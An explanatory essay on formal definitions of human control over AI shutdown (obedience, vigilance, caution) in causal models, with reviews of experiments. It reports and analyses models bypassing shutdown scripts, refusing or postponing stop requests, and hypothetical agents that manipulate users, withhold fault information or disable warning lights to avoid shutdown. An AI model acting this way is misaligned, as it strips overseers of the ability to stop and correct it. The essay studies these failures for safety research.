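# Shutdown instructability, obedience and vigilance: defining human control of AI in causal models

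## The shutdown problem as a causal model

Shutdown instructability is a formal definition of what it takes for a person to control whether an AI system stops. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines it by three conditions: the system stops when the person asks (obedience), the person asks when the system ought to stop (vigilance), and stopping does no harm on average (caution). It is a variant of corrigibility, the older and looser idea of a system that lets people correct it or switch it off and does not work around them. The three conditions have an exact meaning only inside a causal model, a set of variables and rules that describes how the system's actions affect the person's request, the shutdown and the person's welfare.

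### Why a system might avoid shutdown

Utility is a number that ranks outcomes. With almost any utility function, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility can expect a higher score from carrying on than from stopping, since it can do nothing more to raise the score once stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) concluded that such an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown by default, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Telling the agent that it has the wrong goal does not help, because it may understand that its programmers meant something else and still count a correction as a loss by the goal it actually has.

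Soares and colleagues also worked out when manipulation pays. Let p be the chance that the programmers leave the shutdown button alone if the agent behaves normally. A manipulative act raises that chance by δ but costs the agent χ in task value, so that carrying on is then worth v to it. Shutdown is worth c. The agent gains from the act whenever

δ(v − c) > pχ.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. If the agent behaves normally, it expects 5. If it can instead reduce the chance of a press to 10% by an action that lowers the value of carrying on to 9, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it will take that action.

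Philosophers dispute how far this carries over to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for human preferences. Staying on may serve one goal and hurt another, so we can't infer what the agent will do without specifying its goals and their weights. Concluding that an agent would resist shutdown even when staying on would cause an existential catastrophe requires still stronger premises, because a catastrophe would also defeat a great many goals. This seems right as a criticism of confident forecasts. It is a weaker objection to defining control, since one can work out what a controllable system would look like without knowing how common uncontrollable ones will be.

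The experimental evidence is also mixed. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) bypassed the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down.

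A newer and broader test found lower rates of non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and gave each model a tool to check whether the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on software-repair tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In separate runs without the checking tool, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%.

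In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the setting, the model wrote that the task came first, as one would expect from the argument from utility. But on the command-line tasks it more often expressed suspicion of the request (39%), and in about half of the software repair failures it gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason does not establish the underlying motive. Current systems do sometimes carry on after a clear request to stop, mostly at low rates, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to pursuing a goal.

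### The four criteria of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues use the word "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction in many forms. They list four things as the minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
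4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent that it creates has to be corrigible too.

The first criterion is what people usually mean by an off switch. The others are included because an agent could meet the first and still be out of control. It could comply with every request to stop while ensuring that no one ever makes one. It could also let the button fail through neglect, or hand its work to another program that has no button.

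Soares and colleagues chose shutdown as a crude form of correction that is small enough to formalise but already raises the general difficulties. They did not expect advanced AI systems to have literal shutdown buttons. They also admitted that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Their four criteria leave open, for example, how much influence over a person counts as manipulation, and whether an agent still preserves the ability to shut it down if a shutdown would now be a disaster. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt wrote that the field still lacked a formal definition of corrigibility.

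### Causal models, interventions and policies

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its parents (the variables that directly affect it) and from its own outside source of randomness. These sources are independent of one another. Once their values are set, the rules determine the values of all the variables.

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), illustrates the idea with a lawn and a sprinkler. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.5. The grass has a 90% chance of being a kind that thrives only with the sprinkler on, and a 10% chance of being a kind that thrives only with it off. Someone who sees that the lawn is healthy can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. If a gardener instead makes the lawn healthy by transplanting good grass, the probability stays at 0.5, because the new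 grass does not affect the sprinkler.

The gardener's action is an intervention, written do(X=x). It replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged, so its effects travel only downstream. The difference between observing and intervening matters a good deal for shutdown, because a request that a person makes of their own accord carries information about their situation, while a request that an experimenter imposes does not.

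Models of this kind also give the probability of what would have happened under different conditions. For example, if the lawn is healthy, there is a 90% chance that the sprinkler was on and the grass needed it, so there is only a 10% chance that the lawn would have been healthy with the sprinkler off. Carey and Everitt mark hypothetical values with a subscript. They most often use U_{S=0}, the utility that the human would get if something forced a shutdown while the agent's earlier acts stayed the same.

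To add an agent to a structural causal model, one leaves some of the rules blank. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, adopted a proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid and named it the structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Some variables in a SCIM are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are ordinary. A decision has no rule at first, only a list of the variables that the agent can observe when it decides. The agent's policy, written π, is the set of rules by which it chooses each decision from what it observes. With a policy in place, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model again, and probabilities, expected values and interventions are defined as they were in the lawn example. For simplicity, Carey and Everitt consider only policies that involve no randomness of their own.

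One SCIM therefore gives rise to many causal models, one for each policy. A person with the same habits may ask for shutdown at the right moments under one policy and at the wrong moments under another. So whether a person is in control depends on that person and the setting as well as the agent's policy.

### From the request to the shutdown

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any SCIM with one agent and two decisions that contains a causal path through these five variables:

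D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ S ⇢ U

D1 is the agent's decision before the human's request, and D2 is its decision afterwards. H is the request, where H=0 asks for shutdown. S is the shutdown event, where S=0 means that the system and any subagents (other systems it has created or delegated work to) have actually stopped. U is how good the outcome is for the human, regardless of the agent's own objective. The broken arrows indicate that there may be other variables in between. A particular model can also have more arrows, such as one directly from D1 to U for damage the agent does before the request.

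In the earlier model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. In the simplest version, some of its final actions count as shutting down, so choosing to stop is the same as having stopped. Carey and Everitt represent the two separately, as D2 and S, because either can happen without the other. An agent might start a copy of itself on another machine at D1 and then halt on request at D2. The copy keeps running, so S is not 0. Conversely, a person may pull the plug on a robot, in which case the request brings about S=0 whatever the robot chooses at D2. If one judged control by D2 alone, the agent with the running copy would count as controlled, and the robot might not, although its owner can stop it at will.

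The criteria of Soares and colleagues correspond to parts of this path. Manipulation and deception affect the part from D1 to H. A broken button or an uncontrollable subagent interrupts the part from H to S.

Carey and Everitt put no restriction on how the human behaves. H is an ordinary variable whose rule can be anything, so the person may be attentive, distracted or deceived, or may never switch anything off. Earlier work assumed more about the human. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. The human either judges the plan perfectly or makes random mistakes, which become rarer as the stakes rise. They prove that with a perfectly rational human the robot never does better by disabling its switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar proof and adds that, with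 a human of bounded rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

These are predictions about how a certain kind of robot would treat a certain kind of human. A definition of control also has to cover a human who has stopped paying attention, or whose mind the agent has changed, since control is most likely to fail in those cases. H can therefore follow any rule, including one under which the human asks for the wrong thing, and then the agent's willingness to follow instructions is no protection.

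The model covers a single shutdown request, but a system may run for days and receive many instructions. Carey and Everitt treat the model as a snapshot of such an interaction. At any step t, one can set up a separate shutdown problem in which D2 is the t-th decision and D1 stands for all the decisions before it. They add that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, so solving this case is probably the key to handling arbitrary instructions over many steps. The claim about arbitrary instructions is plausible, but they do not prove it.

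### What counts as success

A policy π is beneficial if it gives the human an expected utility of at least zero (E[U] ≥ 0 under π). Any utility scale can be shifted up or down, so the modeller can set zero, the neutral level, at the lowest acceptable outcome. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects any aversion to risk, so they can work with plain averages.

This test is deliberately weak, so a beneficial policy need not be the best available, or even a good one. Because the test is an average, a policy can pass it while harming many of the people it affects, as long as others gain as much.

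### A chatbot that can manipulate

The running example in *Human Control* is a future, highly competent chatbot whose training rewards it for the time that people spend talking to it. Such a bot might shape the conversation so that the user does not ask to leave, or open a new chat window when the user does. Carey and Everitt reduce this to six variables:

- The person's values, l, are 1 if the conversation is good for them and 0 if it is bad, with equal chance. The bot does not see l.
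- The bot manipulates (m=1) or does not (m=0). This is D1.
- The request is h = m XOR l. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- After the request the bot chooses o, where 0 means stop and 1 means carry on. This is D2.
- The shutdown event is s = o. This bot has no subagents, so whatever it chooses happens.
- The person's utility is u = s(2l − 1).

Without manipulation, h equals l, so people ask the bot to stop exactly when the conversation is bad for them. With manipulation, h equals 1 − l, so people whom the conversation harms want to continue, and people who would benefit ask it to stop. In the utility, the factor 2l − 1 is +1 for those who benefit and −1 for those who do not. This factor is multiplied by s, so the utility is zero whenever the bot has stopped.

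Carey and Everitt give names to two policies, respect-obey and manipulate-invert. The other two in the table follow from the same equations.

| Policy | Choices | If l = 0 | If l = 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | m = 0, o = h | h = 0, stops, u = 0 | h = 1, carries on, u = +1 | +1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | m = 1, o = h | h = 1, carries on, u = −1 | h = 0, stops, u = 0 | −1/2 |
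| Manipulate and invert | m = 1, o = 1 − h | h = 1, stops, u = 0 | h = 0, carries on, u = +1 | +1/2 |
| Respect but never stop | m = 0, o = 1 | h = 0, carries on, u = −1 | h = 1, carries on, u = +1 | 0 |

The bot that manipulates and obeys always stops when asked, yet its result is the worst in the table because the manipulation happens before the request. Everyone who asks this bot to stop has l=1, meaning they would have gained by staying. An imposed request, do(H=0), would be equally likely to come from either sort of person, and the bot would stop for both. It would therefore get full marks on a test like the one Biyani and colleagues ran, where the experimenter supplies the request. Such a test measures whether a system stops when asked, so it would miss manipulation that affects how people come to ask.

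Under the policy of manipulating and inverting, the user benefits because the bot disobeys. The bot manipulates people into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, knows it has done so, and then does the opposite of what they request. This benefit is fragile because it depends on the manipulation working. Suppose it works on only a share q of people, while the bot still inverts everyone's request. Expected utility is then q − 1/2, which is zero when half the people resist the manipulation and negative when more than half do.

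The model allows eight policies, since the bot can manipulate or not and has four ways of responding to h. Two have an expected utility of +1/2, two have −1/2, and the four that ignore the request have 0. Of the two best policies, one does what people ask and the other deceives them and then overrules them. Since both have the same expected utility, some other property must make the respectful bot more controllable.

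Respecting people but never stopping brings users an average benefit of exactly zero, so it technically meets the definition of beneficial even though half of the users are worse off for having met the bot. The bot's training would also favour this policy, because if talking time is simply s, a bot that never stops scores 1 on average, while the other three policies in the table score 1/2. The average benefit is zero because equal numbers of people gain and lose from the conversation. If only 40% gained, never stopping would bring −0.2, while respecting and obeying would still bring +0.4.

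## Obedience: stopping whenever a stop is requested

Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if imposing a shutdown request always leads to a shutdown:

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

P is the probability under the agent's policy, and any uncertainty comes from the people and machines around the agent. As before, do(H=0) imposes a stop request whether or not the person would have made one, and S=0 means that the system and its subagents have stopped. Because the model has finitely many possible situations, a probability of one means the agent has to stop in every situation that has any chance of arising under its policy.

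The formula does not restrict what the agent does when nobody asks it to stop. An agent that shuts down as soon as someone switches it on is obedient, and so is the chatbot that manipulates people and then does as they ask. The formula also does not include the person's utility, so one can check obedience without knowing what the person values.

### Requests that nobody happens to make

A weaker property, obedience on distribution, requires only that the agent never disobeys a request that someone actually makes:

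P(H=0 and S≠0) = 0.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers around the clock. It stops whenever it receives a request during the day, but it does not read its messages at night, when a third of its shifts take place. Its supervisor works days and never sends it anything at night, so it has never ignored a request and is obedient on distribution. But if someone imposed a request on a randomly chosen shift, the agent would stop with probability 2/3, so it is not obedient.

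Every obedient agent is also obedient on distribution. If a person asks for shutdown of their own accord, imposing the same request would change nothing, so an agent that stops for every imposed request also stops for every real one. But an agent can be obedient on distribution without being obedient, because real requests arise only in situations where people choose to make them. In the extreme case, an agent that locked its supervisor out of the control room would be obedient on distribution because the supervisor could never make a request.

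An agent can also have a perfect record because it happens to agree with the people who instruct it. Suppose a version of the chatbot can see whether a conversation is good for the user, manipulates no one, and stops exactly when the conversation is bad (o = l). Without manipulation, people ask to stop exactly when it is bad, so the bot would seem to follow every request even though the requests had no effect on it. But half of all imposed requests would fail. For example, the bot would keep talking if a user asked to stop a useful conversation because they had a train to catch.

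Requests that nobody currently makes still matter, because people change their habits. If the company moves its supervisor to the night shift, the server agent will start to ignore requests without any change in its policy. Carey and Everitt use the same kind of change in a proof. They take any agent that is not obedient, find a situation in which it would not stop, and change the person's behaviour so that the person asks for shutdown there. They attach a loss to each ignored request and show that a large enough loss makes the agent harmful on average. For example, suppose each shift is worth 1 to the company and the new night supervisor asks for a stop on one night shift in a hundred. The agent ignores a request on one shift in 300, and it does more harm than good if the loss from each ignored request is more than 299.

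This argument depends on the loss having no upper limit. If the loss from an ignored request were at most 10, the agent would still be beneficial on average as long as it ignored requests on fewer than one shift in eleven. So requiring perfect obedience makes most sense for systems that could do enormous damage, and is probably stricter than necessary for other systems.

### From the agent's decision to an actual stop

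Obedience concerns S rather than D2, so an agent that is willing to stop can still fail the test. Suppose the wire from the off switch to the agent is broken 2% of the time. Even if the agent always stops when it receives the signal, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 0.98, so it is not obedient. This is how the definition captures the demand of Soares and colleagues that a corrigible system repair its safety measures. If the agent could have checked and mended the wire at D1, only a policy of doing so is obedient. If the agent has no way to get the wire fixed, no policy is obedient.

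Subagents cause the same kind of failure further downstream. Something similar can easily happen in current coding tools, even when the model doesn't resist. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested whether three command-line coding agents can stop the background tasks they start. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the stop command reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running in all five runs. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. OpenAI's Codex CLI did stop them, by sending an interrupt to the task's terminal session.

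If a user told Claude Code to stop everything, it could therefore reply that it had, and be honest but wrong. The leftover process may be a simple script rather than another AI system, so it is debatable whether it counts as a subagent. But if it is still doing the agent's work, Claude Code has not stopped everything as the user asked.

Other kinds of work can also continue after an agent stops. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists tasks handed to other agents, actions scheduled for later, and saved instructions that may affect other programs. Stopping the agent can even trigger new activity if a program is set to start a task when the agent's regular signal ends. Lu proposes that the surrounding system record everything each agent starts, in a form the agents cannot alter. To carry out a stop, a controller disables any such trigger before it stops the agent. It also cancels running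 and pending tasks and revokes access, and a separate verifier then checks what is still running. The procedure depends on these records, and if they are incomplete, the shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated work as well.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out similar requirements for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. After the harness accepts a stop, it must not start any tool or send the model a new request. It must also withdraw any open requests for the user's approval and stop the helper agents. This is difficult because a stop can arrive while a tool is running or while the harness is waiting to retry a failed call. The recommended tests therefore send a stop at each phase, and some run thirty times. The requirements allow background work to continue as long as the harness informs the model. That is reasonable for a coding tool, but it is a weaker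 idea of stopping than Carey and Everitt need, at least if the background work includes other agents.

### What counts as shutdown

It is unclear what S=0 means for complicated systems. Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that shutdown needed a definition, but Carey and Everitt found that the question had received little attention since. They cite only one paper on it, which Everitt co-wrote. Unplugging a simple machine is enough to shut it down, but unplugging a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest, in a single sentence, that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

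The two halves of this suggestion can conflict. An agent running a power grid would stop influencing it soonest by shutting off at once, but a responsible handover requires it to keep balancing supply and demand until someone else is ready. Other industries have long faced this problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with escalators, process plants and railways. Anyone can press the stop button beside an escalator, generally safely. Stopping a process plant abruptly can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut it down in a set order. Halting one train affects the rest of the railway network. AI agents add further difficulties because their activity runs across models, tools and cloud services controlled by different organisations, and because a capable agent may work against the stop.

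The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a "safe state", but Perez complains that such provisions rarely specify what a safe state is. Seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. He also had two language models classify some 1,200 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent and the case involved physical harm or an AI agent, the technical means were usually what was missing. The classification may contain errors, but it suggests that many real systems have no working path from H to S.

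What obedience requires depends heavily on how one defines S=0. If it means that the grid controller has cut out, an agent can be perfectly obedient and still cause a blackout, and the harm counts against caution instead. If it means that the agent has completed a safe handover, an agent still running an hour after the request could be complying or stalling. The second definition therefore needs a deadline, or at least a limit on what the agent may do in the meantime. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes such a limit for agents that work on remote computers. After a halt, the agent should complete only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, and unfinished work does not entitle it to continue.

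If a service has to keep running, Lu requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops. The original agent has shut down if the operator supplies the replacement. If the agent appoints its own successor, the service also keeps running, but the successor is a subagent and S is not 0.

A shutdown cannot be relied on to undo effects that have already left the system, such as a message to an outsider or a change to another organisation's computers. If ceasing to influence the world required ending these effects, hardly any agent that had acted could ever shut down. A workable definition therefore has to separate the agent's continuing activity from the consequences of its past activity. A script that the agent scheduled for next week is hard to classify, though Lu would treat it as continuing activity and cancel it.

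### Testing obedience by inserting requests

Obedience concerns behaviour, so a tester can check it without access to the agent's internals. But records of ordinary use are not enough, because they contain only the requests that people chose to make. The server agent's logs would show no ignored requests, but a tester who sent requests on randomly chosen shifts would find that the agent ignored about a third of them. Choosing the moment at random breaks the link between the situation and the request, as do(H=0) does in the model.

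ShutdownMod, a test of language models by Biyani and colleagues, cuts off each recording at a random point and inserts a shutdown request there. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The team used six different requests, ranging from a plain instruction to stop to a warning about the token budget. They took 50 tasks from each of three datasets and inserted each request at ten points in every task.

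Non-compliance was low overall but varied widely between situations. On the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5% of the requests that cited a production emergency, but only 2.3% of those that announced the task's cancellation. Its non-compliance rate was 21.6% in the first tenth of the recordings and 2.9% in the last. On software repair, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate instead rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A tester who tried only one request at one point could therefore have reached very different conclusions depending on which request and point they chose. Models also did not always comply after confirmation of where a request came from. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmation that the signature was valid.

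Compliance as Biyani and colleagues measure it also differs from obedience. They count a response as non-compliant if the model postpones or refuses the shutdown or carries on with the task. Some responses do none of these things but do not register a stop either, for instance because they are empty or in the wrong format. Obedience requires the system to stop, so on a strict reading these are failures too. The three outcomes on the command-line tasks were as follows.

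| Model | Stopped | Non-compliant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

Fable 5 has the lowest non-compliance in the table but only the fifth-highest stopping rate. Some responses in the last column may have announced a stop in ordinary prose, which the scoring did not recognise, so the true stopping rates may be higher.

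A model can also be too willing to stop. In separate runs without signature checks, the team planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A planted request does not count as H=0, because the human did not make it, and the formula does not penalise needless stops. But a high stopping rate can partly reflect a tendency to accept fake requests, which would let an outsider switch the agent off.

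An earlier and much smaller experiment by Munirathinam separated noticing a request from acting on it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check the health of a server over a remote connection, and a halt notice arrived after their first or second command. The models mentioned the notice in none of the 20 runs where it came at the end of a command's output, and in all 20 where it came as a message in the conversation. They did not stop in any of the 40 runs, and carried out about two and a half more commands on average. So the notice in the command output never got from H to D2, while the message did get there and the models continued despite it. Both models are old now, and another model of similar age, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stopped in 80% of runs in a follow-up.

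Munirathinam also had the harness end the session whenever the halt notice appeared, so the model had no choice. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when stopping depended on the model's cooperation. Such enforcement can make even an unwilling agent obedient, as long as nothing the agent has started keeps running elsewhere.

### What a clean record leaves open

Grok 4.6 had no failures in 3,000 tests on software repair. If the tests were independent and the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/3000, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that received a million requests to stop would ignore about a thousand.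 Obedience requires a failure rate of zero, and no finite number of trials can bring the upper limit down to zero.

The 3,000 tests were not independent, since they came from only 50 tasks. If Grok's behaviour depended entirely on the task, they would count as only 50 trials, and the upper limit would be about 6%. The right limit is presumably between that and the figure for 3,000 independent tests, and it applies only to tasks of the same kind. On the command-line tasks, Grok's non-compliance rate was 0.4%, which is above the limit calculated from the software repair tests if they are treated as independent.

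More trials would not help if the agent can distinguish tests from real use. The intervention do(H=0) changes the request and leaves everything upstream unchanged, whereas an artificial request may also reveal that someone is running a test. An agent that stopped only during tests would then look obedient. To check how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. For the two benchmarks, the average was above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. For the developer sessions, it rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the request was included, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a reference set of transcripts from real use. This is encouraging for tests built on real sessions, although the models under test might detect clues that the judges missed.

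ShutdownMod also measures D2 rather than S. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a reply choosing to stop does not show that the process shut down for good. They blocked the task commands that the models proposed, so no model could have left a new program running. The events before the request came from a recording, which a different model may have produced in the developer sessions. But obedience is a property of the whole policy, including anything the agent sets up before anyone asks it to stop. In a fuller test, the agent would work live in a contained environment where it could start programs and delegate tasks, and the tester would ask it to stop at a random moment. Whatever the agent replied, the tester would then check for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work, as Lu wants a verifier to do.

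## Vigilance: requesting shutdown when it is needed

Obedience does little good if nobody asks the agent to stop when it is causing harm. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the person who makes the request. They call a human vigilant if

E[U | Pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} | Pa^H] implies H=0.

Pa^H is the human's information, the variables the request depends on. The left side is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy given that information, and the right side is the expected utility under a forced shutdown. So a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it would be better on average. A human who also requests shutdown when it would not be better is still vigilant.

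### What counts as a lapse

Suppose an agent installs a software update on a company's servers every night unless its supervisor first asks it to stop. The update is sound with probability 0.9 and faulty with probability 0.1. Installing a sound update is worth 1 to the company, installing a faulty one is worth −5, and stopping is worth 0. A warning light comes on when the update is faulty, and the agent obeys every request. The supervisor is vigilant if she asks the agent to stop whenever the light comes on.

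Carey and Everitt use an indicator, C, which is 0 when the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise. An agent ensures vigilance if P(C=0) = 1 under its policy. Suppose the supervisor is tired and misses one warning in ten. On a night with a warning, the expected utility is then 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, which is less than the 0 from a shutdown, so she should request one. She fails to request it on a tenth of the nights with a warning, or one night in a hundred overall, so P(C=0) is 0.99 and the agent does not ensure vigilance.

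Carey and Everitt admit that certainty is a strict requirement, and they expect some existing methods to fall short of it. They justify it, as they do perfect obedience, by the possibility of very large losses. The tired supervisor lapses one night in a hundred, so the company would be better off without the agent if a faulty update cost more than 90.

If the supervisor never misses a warning, the agent stops on every warning night and the company gets 0, the same as under a forced shutdown. The left side of the formula is then no longer below the right, so strictly speaking the condition does not require her to request shutdown. This oddity is harmless, because the requirement returns as soon as she becomes less reliable. For an obedient agent, vigilance amounts to never letting it continue when, on the available information, continuing is worse than stopping.

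The expected utilities are the true averages in the model, whatever the supervisor believes. If she ignores the light because she wrongly thinks it is broken, she is not vigilant, even if the mistake is understandable. The formula also compares the agent's policy with shutdown rather than with zero. If shutdown would have a utility of −3 because the company had come to depend on the agent, a vigilant supervisor could let the agent continue doing harm with a utility of −1. Carey and Everitt address that case with their third condition, caution.

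### The same person with a different agent

Because vigilance depends on the agent's actual policy, a person can lose it without changing their behaviour. Suppose the supervisor responds to every warning. The company then switches to a new version of the agent that also deletes backups on nights when the light is off. If the deletions do more harm than the updates do good, she now fails to request shutdown on most of the nights when she should. On the other hand, someone who sleeps through every shift is vigilant if the agent never does anything worse than stopping.

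Carey and Everitt conclude that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and interaction. This makes vigilance much harder to certify than obedience. A developer can send a model thousands of shutdown requests before release, but whether users will request shutdown when it is needed depends on who they are, what they can see and how busy they are.

A supervisor can be vigilant with any agent by requesting shutdown every time. She would need no information to do this, but the company would never get an update. Carey and Everitt point out that more information, especially about what the agent is going to do, lets a person be vigilant with fewer requests. Suppose a faulty update costs the company 10. Without the light, letting the agent carry on brings 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average, so a vigilant supervisor has to stop it every night. With the light, she has to stop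 it only one night in ten, and the company gains 0.9 a night on average.

### Vigilance without good judgement

Carey and Everitt's definition implies, though they do not say so, that a person can be vigilant even if the agent has corrupted their judgement. An example is the chatbot that manipulates people and then inverts their requests. The person's values and the manipulation both affect the request, so both belong to Pa^H, although the person is presumably unaware of the manipulation.

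This bot stops talking to anyone the conversation harms and continues with everyone else, so nobody is worse off than under a forced shutdown. The vigilance condition therefore never requires a shutdown request, and P(C=0) is 1. The policy ensures vigilance, but it is not shutdown instructable because it is disobedient.

If the bot manipulates people and then obeys them, they make the same requests. But those whom the conversation harms get −1 when they could have had 0, so half of the users are not vigilant. The users' state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the bot's response differs. So finding that people are vigilant is not evidence that the agent has left their judgement alone, unless we also know that the agent obeys them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a related gap, that an agent might manipulate someone *into* being vigilant if it does enough good to make up for the manipulation.

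### Information that the agent keeps back

The definition also does not require the agent to inform the human. Suppose a faulty update is worth −5, as before, but there is no warning light. The agent tests each update and knows which ones are faulty, but it installs them all and tells nobody, because its training rewards it for every update installed. The supervisor cannot tell on which nights the update is faulty. Given what she knows, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 on average, which is better than stopping, so she is vigilant even if she never objects.

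If the agent told her the test results, she would stop it on the bad nights and the average would rise to +0.9. By staying silent, the agent loses the company 0.5 a night and avoids a shutdown one night in ten. Yet the agent meets all three conditions: it would stop if she asked, she is vigilant, and a forced shutdown does no harm.

*Human Control* says that the main worry about manipulation in the shutdown setting is that a powerful agent will use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. It claims that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways. This is hard to reconcile with the update agent, which does so by withholding information. The agent could also lie by reporting every night that the update had passed its tests. The supervisor would then see the same message each time, so the average given that message would still be +0.4.

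A narrower version of the claim holds. An agent that ensures vigilance cannot use silence or lies to make carrying on worse, on average, than stopping. In the example, a supervisor who doesn't request shutdown counts as vigilant only if the harm from a faulty update is no more than 9. Above that, a vigilant but uninformed supervisor would stop the agent every night, and an agent that wanted to install updates would do better to tell her which ones were faulty. So the condition gives the agent a reason to be open when secrecy would make it harmful overall, but not when secrecy only reduces the benefit.

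An agent can even produce vigilance by removing information. Suppose the warning light works but the supervisor always ignores it, so she lapses one night in ten. If the agent disconnects the light, nothing she observes calls for a request, and P(C=0) rises from 0.9 to 1. The company's average stays at +0.4. The supervisor now counts as vigilant, even though disabling a warning device is clearly contrary to what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent.

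One possible repair is to calculate the expected utilities with the agent's information as well as the human's. The supervisor would then fail the condition on every night when the agent knew of a fault and she did not request shutdown, so the agent could ensure vigilance only by telling her about the fault or by not installing the update. However, a tester would have to find out what the agent knows, so observing its behaviour might no longer be enough.

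### An assistant that shares the human's goals

The update agent stays silent because its goal differs from its supervisor's. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the human and the assistant share a goal but have different information. Its model keeps the three options of the off-switch game (act, switch off, or wait for the human's decision). Both players receive the same payoff, but each observes only part of the situation.

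In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
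|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would bring −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would bring +2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the expected payoff rises to 7/4, the highest they can reach without communicating. This helps because legacy code is fairly safe to run, but a user on version 1.0 who could not see which code it was would have blocked it.

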